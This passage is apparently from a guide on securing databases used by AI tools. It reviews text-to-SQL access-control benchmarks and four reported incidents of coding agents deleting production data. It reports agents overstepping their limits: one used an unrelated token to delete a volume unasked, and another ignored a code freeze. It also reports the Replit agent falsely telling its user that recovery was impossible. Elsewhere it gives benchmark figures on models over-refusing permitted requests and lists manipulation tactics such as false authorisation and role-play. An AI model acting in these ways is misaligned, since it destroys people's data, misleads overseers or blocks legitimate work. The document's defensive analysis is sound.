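PostgreSQL reports 12 deleted rows with the correct policy and 1,000 with the faulty one. A shop owner who can't read either policy can still ask a specialist to run this test and check the number.

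## Can instructions to the model replace permissions?

Writing and testing database roles takes a specialist, but the shop's owner can add a rule to the tool's instructions in a minute without ever having seen a GRANT command. The rule could be "Marketing staff may see customers' regions but not their names. Refuse any request that needs a name." The tool sends this text to the model along with the schema and the question, and the model should reply with either a SQL statement or a refusal.

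PostgreSQL enforces a grant or a row-level policy by applying the same check to every statement. If the restriction is only a written instruction, the model has to work out which columns a question needs, check whether the instruction allows them and refuse if it doesn't. Models sometimes fail to do this, and researchers have measured how often.

### Deciding what a model should refuse

*Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added user roles to 3,160 questions from Spider, BIRD and LiveSQLBench, covering 53 databases. It paired each question with every role for its database, producing 21,502 cases.

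A language model drafted the roles. A model given only a school's schema may create a teacher role that can read teachers' salaries but not students' grades. Fei and colleagues therefore had the model first infer what the database is for, then who uses it, and then which columns and operations each role needs. Software rejected sets of roles that were nearly identical, or that allowed almost everything or almost nothing. Four people with database experience reviewed the rest, and a set passed if at least three of them approved it. Of the 53 sets, 28 passed on the first draft and 16 on the second, and the reviewers revised the other nine.

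Fei and colleagues also gave each database two or three broad administrator roles with randomly chosen gaps in their access. These roles account for about 40% of the cases and are less realistic. Leaving them out hardly changed the best models' results on Spider, but it lowered the violation rate of GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, from 17.0% to 10.9%.

A permission in this benchmark is a combination of a table, a column and an operation. A program extracts the permissions that the reference statement for a question uses, and then applies this rule:

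> Allow the request if Perm(Y*) ⊆ Π. Otherwise deny it.

Y* is the reference statement, Perm(Y*) is the set of permissions it uses, and Π is the set of permissions the role has. For "How many orders have real customers placed?", the reference statement reads orders.customer_id, customers.id and customers.is_test. If the role lacks permission to read is_test, the model should refuse, even though the answer is a single number that doesn't reveal any customer's is_test value.

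The rule is only as reliable as the reference statements, and Jin and Zhu's audit found many faults in BIRD's. If the shop's reference statement did not account for test customers, the benchmark would count a correct refusal from a role without access to is_test as a mistake.

Fei and colleagues count a violation if the model writes SQL for a request it should have refused, or if its SQL uses anything outside the role's permissions. They count an over-refusal if the model refuses a request that the role's permissions cover. Both rates are shares of all requests, so they are smaller than they would be as shares of only the forbidden or only the permitted requests.

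### How often models broke the rules

Fei and colleagues ran every question five times, each time with a randomly chosen role. Each model received the role's permissions in its prompt and had no special training for the task.

| | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases the model should refuse | 47% | 65% | 76% |
| GPT-5, violations | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5, over-refusals | 2.0% | 0.7% | 4.5% |
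| Claude Sonnet 4.5, violations | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, over-refusals | 3.0% | 1.8% | 8.6% |
| Snowflake-Arctic-R1-7B, violations | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |
| Snowflake-Arctic-R1-7B, over-refusals | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Snowflake's small open model specialises in SQL. Its violation rate on BIRD was 65.1%, about the same as the share of requests it should have refused, so it answered practically everything despite the rules. It was also one of the better models at writing SQL without restrictions, so an operator who chooses a model by its benchmark score could easily end up with one like this.

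The commercial models' over-refusals are also more serious than they look. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly refused 8.6% of all LiveSQLBench requests, but only about 24% of those requests call for an answer, so it refused roughly a third of the requests it should have answered.

Violations became more frequent as the questions got harder. GPT-5's rate on BIRD rose from 9.4% on simple questions to 13.3% on the hardest, and across all models, violation rates rose with the number of joins. Reasoning before answering seems to help a lot. On BIRD, the reasoning variant of DeepSeek V3.2 broke the rules in 8.8% of cases, compared with 49.9% for the coder variant.

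Fei and colleagues also tested row-level rules, such as limiting a role to rows from one region, in a small set of 298 cases. GPT-5 violated the rules in 2.2% of cases but wrongly refused 9.2%.

Newer models have since replaced these and would probably do better, but there seem to be no comparable tests of models released in 2026. The most recent model in a similar test is Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025. In *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026) gave it finer rules, which might, for example, let a statement average a salary column but not list the salaries. It broke them in 20.4% of requests based on Spider and 17.8% of those based on BIRD. These rates are higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but the rules were harder to follow, so they don't show that the newer model was worse at following rules.

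### Hiding the forbidden columns

Hiding the columns a model shouldn't read can increase its permission violations. When Fei and colleagues removed everything outside the role's permissions from the schema description on the BIRD benchmark, GPT-5-mini's violation rate rose from 12.7% to 26.8%.

The breakdown of the violations helps explain this. With the full schema, GPT-5-mini committed about 194 violations over 1,534 questions. In about 126 of these, the SQL used only permitted columns, but the model should have refused because the question called for others. When the forbidden columns were hidden, the number of such cases rose to about 266. The model also guessed the names of real but hidden columns more often, 144 times, up from 69. Statements that broke the rules but returned the right result fell from 43 to 30.

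Suppose marketing staff may not read the amount column in the shop's orders table, and one of them asks which region brings in the most money. If the table description given to the model includes the column and the rule against using it, the model has a clear reason to refuse. If the description omits the column, the model may instead count the orders in each region and name the region with the most orders. The database runs this query because the role can read every column in it, and no restricted data leaks. But the user gets no warning that the model answered a different question, and no grant can prevent this error.

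The other four models in this experiment, all open, broke the rules less often when the columns were hidden. DeepSeek's coder variant, for instance, went from 49.9% to 40.1%. Three of the four had used forbidden columns about 500 to 590 times per run, and hiding the names cut this by more than half. The fourth, Gemma 3 27B, had rarely used them, and its smaller improvement came mainly from fewer failures to refuse. GPT-5-mini is the only strong model in the comparison, so it isn't clear how far its result applies to others.

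An operator can hide part of a schema from the model without intending to. In PostgreSQL, the standard list of columns, `information_schema.columns`, shows a role only those it has some permission to use. If a tool connects under a narrow role and builds its description of the database from this list, the description omits the other columns, such as order amounts. The operator could add a line saying that other columns exist and that the model should refuse rather than substitute something else. Fei and colleagues didn't test such a line.

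### Training a model to refuse

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a task, had a clearer effect. Fei and colleagues trained two open models on questions from Spider with roles attached, where the right response was either the reference SQL or a standard refusal. On new Spider questions, the violation rate of Llama-3-SQLCoder-8B fell from 50.4% to 5.6%. But its over-refusal rate rose from zero to 20.4%, and the share of permitted requests it answered correctly fell from 61% to 45%. The other model, Qwen2.5-14B, changed in much the same way.

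On BIRD, which the models hadn't trained on, the Llama model answered 17% of permitted requests correctly, down from 38%. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly learned to refuse more often rather than to apply access rules. A business could fine-tune a model on its own database, but it might have to repeat this whenever the roles change.

Adding worked examples to the prompt was cheaper but unreliable. With up to six examples, half of them refusals, one model improved slightly, another got worse, and GPT-5-mini hardly changed.

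### A second model as a checker

Another approach is to separate writing SQL from checking it. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) converted Spider and BIRD to PostgreSQL and gave each database four roles, the broadest with full access and the narrowest limited to a few harmless tables. In one arrangement, a single model read the policy, decided whether to refuse and wrote the SQL. In the other, a generator wrote SQL without seeing the policy, and a verifier then checked the statement against the policy and approved or blocked it.

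The results are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall both when a system lets forbidden requests through and when it blocks permitted ones. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, adding a verifier raised the score from 0.80 to 0.88 on Spider and from 0.70 to 0.85 on BIRD. All four models tested improved with a verifier when the prompt contained no examples. When the prompt did contain examples, GPT-4o-mini did worse with a verifier than alone.

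The verifier's task is easier in one respect, because it can read the columns off a finished statement instead of predicting them from a question. But it is still a language model reading a text, and longer policies caused more mistakes. On BIRD, the score of the GPT-4o-mini pair fell from 0.90 for policies of about 2,700 characters to 0.69 for policies of about 22,700. Klisura and colleagues also report that the share of requests it wrongly permitted rose from 5.5% to 33%. The size of that increase is uncertain, because it is hard to reconcile with their report that the pair caught 97% of forbidden requests under the long policies.

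Miyamoto and colleagues had less success with a verifier. When a small open model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, checked its own SQL, violations on the Spider questions fell from 30.7% to 13.0%, but the share of permitted requests that received a usable statement also fell, from 74% to 42%. They observe that a verifier tends to miss the same violations as the generator when the two are the same model.

An ordinary program did better as a checker. It compared each statement with the rules and sent violations back to the model up to three times. Claude Opus 4.5's violation rate fell from 20.4% to 0.5% on the Spider questions and from 17.8% to 5.0% on BIRD. The program had also detected the statements that still broke the rules after the last attempt, so it could have blocked them.

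Miyamoto and colleagues' own system goes further and removes forbidden columns from the model's choices as it writes each word of the SQL. Its violation rate was 0% with three open models. The method works only for basic SQL, without features such as window functions, and only with models whose inner workings the developer can modify, which rules out most commercial ones. As with a grant, the guarantee comes from a fixed rule in a program rather than from the model's reading of an instruction.

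### What a 3% violation rate adds up to

Suppose a tool is instructed to refuse forbidden requests but still writes SQL for 3% of them. If that instruction is the only protection, the database runs 300 forbidden statements for every 10,000 such requests. A single `SELECT name FROM customers` is enough to reveal the whole customer list.

GPT-5's 2.6% violation rate on Spider may understate how often it failed on forbidden requests, because it is a share of all requests and only 47% were forbidden. If all the violations came from forbidden requests, GPT-5 failed on about 5.6% of them, or roughly 560 in 10,000. The same calculation for BIRD gives about 1,600 in 10,000. These are upper limits, because some violations occur on permitted requests. Many of the statements would also reveal nothing forbidden, as GPT-5-mini's substitutions show.

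An average also understates the risk from somebody who keeps trying. If every rewording had an independent 3% chance of success, a person who tried 23 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a determined person wouldn't choose the wording at random. Fei and colleagues' questions come from ordinary benchmarks and don't try to talk the model out of its rules. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), which presents a test of access rules outside SQL, lists some ways to do that, including false claims of authorisation, pressure or urgency, and role-play. The wording of a request doesn't change a database role's permissions.

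A low violation rate also doesn't measure how much damage the tool could do if it broke a rule. Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that evaluations should cover the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as the behaviour that testers observe. A tool that refuses all 10,000 forbidden requests in a test can still empty the orders table if it connects to the database as that table's owner. Some agents have already ignored written rules and deleted production data.

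### What written rules are good for

The instruction is still useful alongside permissions. When a marketing employee asks for customers' names, PostgreSQL returns only "permission denied for table customers", although the role can read three of that table's columns. If the instruction includes the policy, the model can explain that names are off limits and offer a count by region instead.

Checking the policy before writing SQL can also save work. In a later version of their paper, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,000 requests to two agents. One wrote SQL straight away and tried up to three more times if it failed, while the other checked the policy first. Checking first reduced the calls wasted on forbidden requests from 3,168 to 734, and the average response time from 4.4 seconds to 0.5. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of checking, because a connector that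 stopped at the first permission error would probably avoid most of the waste too.

Fei and colleagues regard enforcement in the database as complementary for a similar reason. The database can reject an unauthorised statement, but the user is then left without an answer, and the rejection doesn't show whether the tool should have refused earlier or could have answered with permitted columns. If the model refuses a request that the role's permissions allow, the database never receives a statement and can't correct the mistake. Their benchmark measures these failures, and they say they don't want a language model to replace the database's own checks.

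An operator can therefore use both, with the grants as the limit and the instruction as an explanation of it. The two can drift apart, though. If the developer lets the tool read the amount column but forgets to update the text, the tool will go on refusing questions about revenue. It is safer to generate the text from the permissions themselves:

```sql
SELECT table_name, column_name, privilege_type
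FROM information_schema.column_privileges
WHERE grantee = 'shop_tool';
```

This lists the columns that the role itself may read or change. It leaves out row-level policies, anything the role inherits from another role, and DELETE, which applies to whole tables, so somebody still has to describe those by hand.

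## What happened when AI tools deleted production data?

PocketOS, the company that lost data through a hosting token, had also given its coding agent written safety rules, but the agent still deleted the production database on 24 April 2026. This is the best documented of four such deletions in 2025 and 2026 because both the founder and the hosting company have described it. Most information about the other three comes from the people whose data was deleted.

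### PocketOS and a token meant for domain names

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use for reservations, payments and customer records. The day after the deletion its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published an account on X. The agent belonged to Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it came across a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It found a token in a file unrelated to the task and sent one request to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems:

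```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

The volume was the virtual disk that held the production database. Crane puts the time for the deletion at nine seconds.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the same request, so the two sides agree on what the agent did. The request was not SQL, so no grant or row-level policy could have stopped it, and there was no transaction to roll back.

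The two accounts differ on whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane, who had created the token to add and remove domain names, says that Railway's tokens can't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab says that this token covered the whole account, but that Railway also offers narrower ones, down to a single project and environment. He concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work needed. The project and environment levels he describes limit where a token works, but not which operations it permits, so a token for managing the production site's domains could probably still have deleted the production volume.

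Press accounts also disagree about how long the damage lasted. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. By then, PocketOS was already running again on a three-month-old backup. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor labelled as AI-generated, describes the 30 hours as an outage and records "significant data loss" without mentioning any recovery.

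Because of the gap in the data, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had become his customers in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, but the payment system still had them and went on charging them.

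Railway then recovered the data. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say this took 30 minutes from when the two got in touch, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, while *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) says the data was recovered "apparently in full". No outside party seems to have checked these accounts.

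Crane had believed, with good reason, that the backups were gone too. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the control panel, and that Railway separately keeps offsite "disaster backups" in case hardware or a data centre fails. He doesn't say which copy Railway restored.

At the time, a person who deleted a volume in Railway's control panel had 48 hours to undo it, but a volumeDelete request sent by a program had no such delay. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests. If the delay had applied to them in April, Crane could have restored the volume himself soon after noticing the loss. Only Railway could make that change, but Crane could have kept a recent backup somewhere else, which would have reduced the gap in the data from three months to perhaps a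 day.

Crane knew his own product and had written rules for the agent, but he didn't know what his token could do or that Railway stored the backups with the data. The location of the backups was in Railway's documentation. Knowing SQL would not have helped him with either gap.

### Replit's Agent and a code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software, but Replit's agent deleted his live database anyway (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). Replit's chief executive responded publicly.

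The freeze existed only as an instruction. The agent had been told not to touch anything, but it could still write to the production database. After the deletion it told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and the data were gone for good. According to the software blogger Jack Vanlightly, Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. (This rollback returns an app's data to an earlier saved state and is unrelated to the SQL command ROLLBACK.)

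The false statement could have done more harm than the deletion. An owner who believed it might have started again with an empty database, or paid somebody to rebuild records that could have been restored with a few clicks. To avoid this, Lemkin didn't need to know much about databases, only that the tool might be wrong about its own recovery options.

Withholding write access to production would have prevented the deletion. Replit's current separation of development and production databases does this.

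### A course platform and the wrong list

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February 2026 he lost the database of its course platform, with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He has told the story under the name alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and again in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

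Grigorev used Terraform to manage his systems on the cloud provider AWS. Terraform is a program that creates and deletes cloud services from a written description. It lists the services it manages in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list.

Grigorev wanted to use the coding agent Claude Code to add a new website to his existing setup. The agent advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he refused, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed laptops, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing services and began to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new services and stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.

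Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive containing the old state file and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the list of duplicates with the list of production services. Grigorev didn't notice. When the agent proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the cleanup, that made sense to him and he let it run. The command deleted the production database, the network and the servers.

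Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. But the backups had disappeared with the database, and AWS support confirmed that the deletion request had included them. He upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see from his own account. Exactly 24 hours after the deletion, AWS restored the snapshot, which included a table with 1,943,200 rows.

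AWS has a deletion protection setting that blocks the deletion of a database until someone turns the setting off. It would have stopped the destroy command from removing the database. Grigorev has since enabled it, along with a similar setting in Terraform. He points out that anyone with sufficient access can turn these protections off by command, so they guard against a mistaken `destroy` but not against an agent that turns them off first.

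Grigorev's case shows that expertise may not be enough. He teaches Terraform and says he could change this setup if somebody woke him in the night. But he didn't have an accurate picture of its current state, because he didn't know which list was in the folder or whether the agent had finished deleting. He also didn't know that deleting an AWS database could delete its backups. In the interview, he says he doesn't blame Claude, but he also says he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run `destroy` if he had been working by hand. That is plausible, but nobody else can confirm it.

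### A shadow database that was the real one

The fourth deletion happened in late July 2026, and there is less evidence for it than for the others. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), an entry in a public collection of AI failures, traces it to a Reddit post by one developer. Another report in the same entry dates it to early August, which can't be right, because a Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), described it on 30 July.

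The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database of a personal website, hosted by Supabase. He let the agent run commands and repair problems with the schema and the content. It worked with Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through migrations, which are files of recorded changes to the schema. To plan a change, the version in use replays the whole series of migrations in a scratch database called a shadow database. The agent ran a command of this form:

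```
prisma migrate diff ... --shadow-database-url [production address]
```

Prisma empties the shadow database before it replays the migrations, so in this case it emptied all 22 production tables. It then began to rebuild the schema from an outdated folder of migrations, so two tables missing from that folder, BlogPost and ApiKey, disappeared completely. According to Antipov, the site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, the settings for 21 comparison pages, and its users, reviews and likes. Backups covered part of the lost data, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest.

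According to headlines, the agent confused production with a test environment. The command fits that explanation, but it also fits the agent misunderstanding what the shadow option does. In either case, Prisma treated the address as disposable because the agent supplied it as the shadow database.

Prisma's documentation already warned against giving both settings the same address. Writing for Prisma, Will Madden (2026) says in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the shadow database "gets wiped at the start of every run, with no prompt". Prisma normally creates this database itself, but some hosting companies don't allow that, so their customers have to supply an address. Madden calls such deletions failures of the tools, not the agents, and says that Prisma 8 works out database changes without a shadow database. He is promoting that version, but he is admitting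 a fault in his company's earlier ones.

Unlike the PocketOS deletion, this one took place inside the database, so a read-only role would have blocked the agent's attempt to empty the tables. But the developer also wanted the agent to change the schema, which requires the owner's rights, so the practical solution was to give it a copy of the database and no production password. A filter for dangerous words would not have caught the command, because it contains neither "drop" nor "reset", and "diff" suggests a harmless comparison.

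The developer described the project as "vibe coded", meaning that he had built it by prompting models. He may never have heard of a shadow database, but he would not have needed to if he had known that he was giving the AI tool an account with permission to empty every table.

### What the agents wrote afterwards

Three of these agents apologised or accepted blame in writing. Replit's agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part". Claude Opus 5 reported that the database was destroyed and that it was responsible. The PocketOS agent wrote the longest statement, listing the safety rules it said it had broken. Crane, who published the statement, calls it "the agent on the record".

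The model's confession in the PocketOS case is weak evidence of how it arrived at the deletion request. A language model answers questions about its earlier actions as it answers any others, by producing text that fits the conversation. When the model confessed, the conversation already contained the rules, the deletion and a user asking for an explanation, so a confession would fit well whether or not it was accurate.

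The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The widespread explanation that it mistook a production volume for a staging one comes from this statement. That explanation might be true, but neither the request nor Railway's account establishes it. Abdelwahab's interpretation, that the agent judged deletion a reasonable step towards fixing something else, is also an inference from what the agent did.

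The confession also overstates what the written rules cover. The rule it quotes at greatest length forbids destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, and doesn't mention volumes or databases. The spirit of the rule arguably covers both, but anyone who wants to fix the rules would learn more from reading them than from the agent's claim that it broke them all.

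Statements in such texts can be useful when they can be checked. Crane could check "You never asked me to delete anything" by reading the conversation. The developer learned from Claude Opus 5's announcement within minutes that something had gone wrong, and could confirm it with one query. But Lemkin's agent was just as definite about the rollback, and it was wrong. An operator investigating a deletion should work from the commands, the credential and the hosting company's logs, and treat anything the agent writes as a lead to check.

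Quotations from an agent may be inexact. In Grigorev's post, Claude recommends `terraform destroy` as "cleaner and simpler". In his interview, he said Claude had called deleting things one by one boring. He was probably retelling the second version from memory, but only a saved log could confirm what the agent wrote.

### Copies that outlast a deletion

PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both recovered their data from copies that their owners couldn't see. The owners were lucky, but the copies survived because a credential that can't reach a backup can't delete it. Grigorev now exports a nightly backup to storage that isn't tied to the database or to Terraform. He also has AWS restore a backup every night and run a query on it, since an untested backup may be unusable.

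A nightly backup still misses changes made after it runs. Suppose the shop's database is backed up at 2 a.m. and a tool deletes all the orders at 3.15 p.m. The backup contains none of the orders placed in the 13 hours in between. Point-in-time recovery can restore most of them. PostgreSQL records every change in a write-ahead log before it updates the tables. An operator who keeps a full backup and an unbroken series of these log files can restore the backup and have PostgreSQL replay the changes up to a chosen moment, such as 3.14 p.m.

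The operator should do this on a second server, then copy only the missing orders into production. Rolling the whole production database back to 3.14 would erase any orders customers placed between the deletion and its discovery. The operator also needs to store the log files away from the production volume. If PocketOS had kept them on that volume, the agent would have deleted them with everything else.

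With delayed deletion, the hosting company marks a volume for removal but keeps it for a fixed time, 48 hours at Railway, in case the owner objects. The owner can recover all the data quickly if somebody notices in time. The delay doesn't protect against an SQL statement that empties a table, because it applies only when the volume itself is deleted.

A few weeks after the PocketOS case, docrocket-mad reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that a DROP SCHEMA command had destroyed the bookings, customer records and financial records of a children's science education business. The business, a Railway customer, had no backups and asked Railway to use the disaster backups that Railway had mentioned in its post about PocketOS. Someone replied on the forum that those backups cover damage to the infrastructure, but here the volume was intact and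 the database had carried out a valid command. Railway couldn't reverse individual queries. The customer had copied the database's files before any restart and was trying to reconstruct the data from the write-ahead log. It is unclear from the thread who or what ran the command.

The table compares how four measures would have affected the deletions. The entries for SaaStr assume the agent deleted the data with SQL commands, which is likely for a tool of this kind.

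| Measure | PocketOS | SaaStr | Course platform | Prisma project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only role in the database | No effect | Blocks the deletion | No effect | Blocks the deletion |
| 48-hour delay on deleting a volume or server | Full recovery by the owner | No effect | Full recovery by the owner | No effect |
| Nightly backup in a separate account | Loses up to a day | Loses up to a day | Loses up to a day | Loses up to a day |
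| Point-in-time recovery, with the log stored separately | Loses minutes at most | Loses minutes at most | Loses minutes at most | Loses minutes at most |

Of the first two rows, one covers commands inside the database and the other covers the infrastructure it runs on. The last two rows cover both, but they only limit a loss. They also take time, and the shop may be closed while they are under way.

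### Do AI tools delete data more often than people?

People make the same mistakes. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes while trying to get a database to start (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The customer had used the same volumeDelete request and mentioned no AI tool. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway's later account of its disaster backups raises the question of whether it could have recovered this volume too, but the thread ends with the employee's answer.

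The best-known deletion by a person happened at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. Late one evening in January 2017, an engineer was repairing a copy of the production database on a secondary server. He meant to clear that server's data folder but ran the command on the primary server. He stopped it within seconds, but most of the data was already gone. The regular backups had been failing unnoticed. GitLab recovered from a snapshot that an engineer happened to have taken about six hours earlier, and lost the changes made since then.

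GitLab's engineer confused two servers, as Grigorev confused two lists. Both discovered only afterwards that the backups they had counted on weren't there. An AI tool's speed made little difference in these cases, since a person can also destroy a database with one command. In the PocketOS case, the AI tool searched unrelated files for a token and used it without telling anyone. An engineer with the same credential problem in staging would be unlikely to do that, though they might delete the wrong volume.

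These incidents don't show whether AI tools or people delete data more often for the amount of work they do. Suppose that in one month AI tools delete 20 production databases and people delete 40. If the tools made a tenth of all database changes that month, their rate of deletions per change would be four and a half times the human rate, but if they made half of the changes, it would be half the human rate. Nobody seems to have published the counts needed to calculate these rates, and a fair comparison would also have to account for differences in tasks and permissions.

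Published cases can't substitute for the missing count of deletions either, because some get far more attention than others. Leib reports that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views. The forum thread about the same request, eleven days earlier, received one reply. An AI agent's confession makes a better story than a customer's deletion of the wrong volume, so collections of news reports will contain more cases of the first kind. They may also miss cases where an AI tool deleted data and the company kept it quiet.

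It isn't always clear whether the AI or a person caused an incident. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over outages at Amazon. Internal documents had listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but somebody removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon says that only one of them involved AI, and that it was caused by a user's error, which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too far. Madden writes that people deleted databases with Prisma's reset command before agents did, partly because older versions of Prisma suggested it as the next step. Grigorev's deletion could be attributed to either the agent or him. The agent unpacked the file and proposed the command, and he saw `terraform destroy` on his screen and let it continue.

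## When does approval by a person protect the data?

An approval step is a point where a tool must wait for a person to accept an action. Grigorev in effect had one when he let `terraform destroy` run, but it didn't help him.

An approval step works only if the person sees the exact action and understands what it will do to the data. They also need time to check it and must be able to refuse without a penalty, such as losing an afternoon's work or annoying a colleague who is waiting for the result. Grigorev saw the exact command and was free to refuse it, but he was wrong about what it would delete.

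### The same change in two prompts

Suppose an employee has entered "Nord" instead of "North" as the region of nine customers in the shop's database. The owner asks the AI tool to correct this, and the tool writes:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET region = 'North' WHERE region LIKE 'Nor%';
```

A typical prompt shows this line, the question "Run this statement?" and two buttons. The owner sees nothing alarming and clicks Yes. A better prompt adds some facts from the database:

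| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Request | Correct "Nord" to "North" |
| Database | Production |
| Rows the statement writes | 240 |
| Nord to North | 9 customers |
| Northwest to North | 37 customers |
| North to North (no change) | 194 customers |
| Undo | Restore the old regions from the table customers_region_old |

Even an owner who can't read a LIKE pattern can see that 37 customers in the Northwest are about to lose their region. The total of 240 alone might not have been enough warning, because it could seem plausible to an owner with about 200 customers in the North.

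The undo line matters because a second UPDATE can't repair this mistake. Once all 240 customers have the region North, nothing in the table distinguishes the 37 from the rest, so the tool has to save the old values before the update runs. The connector should get the counts from the database. If the model writes them, they may describe the intended change instead of the one the statement would make.

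Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much such information helps. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions by an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Each person made 12 decisions, and in half of them the action broke a restriction that the user had set. Groups of 20 saw different prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
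|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two prompts favoured the new arrangement by 7.9 points, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions, although half of the actions they reviewed were unsafe. An operator who sees one unsafe action in a thousand will probably be less alert.

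Some of the unsafe actions looked harmless on their own. In one scenario, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. A database tool could do the same by copying the customers table into a new `report` table and then asking permission to run `GRANT SELECT ON report TO marketing;`. Nobody can judge that statement without knowing what the tool put in the table. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 such actions whether they saw the log or the prompt that stated the consequence.

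### How people respond to prompts

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. These figures don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% of them were harmless.

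Anthropic also ran a more informative test, with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers also had no data of their own to lose, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was replacing these prompts with a model. But even if people working on their own projects refused four times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve nearly half of them.

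In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read an agent's permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said an agent stops being faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which matter most for a database.

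A smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), found that 13 of 16 users chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect (some reports belong to both groups). These reports can't show how often approval fails, because nobody files one when a prompt prevents the damage.

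Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, considers the rise in interruptions small. Many interruptions are unrelated to danger. Users interrupted most often to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

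Watching an AI tool as it runs works reasonably well for code, because a developer can usually restore the previous version of a file, but badly for a DELETE on a production table, which can finish and commit before anyone clicks Stop.

### Automation bias

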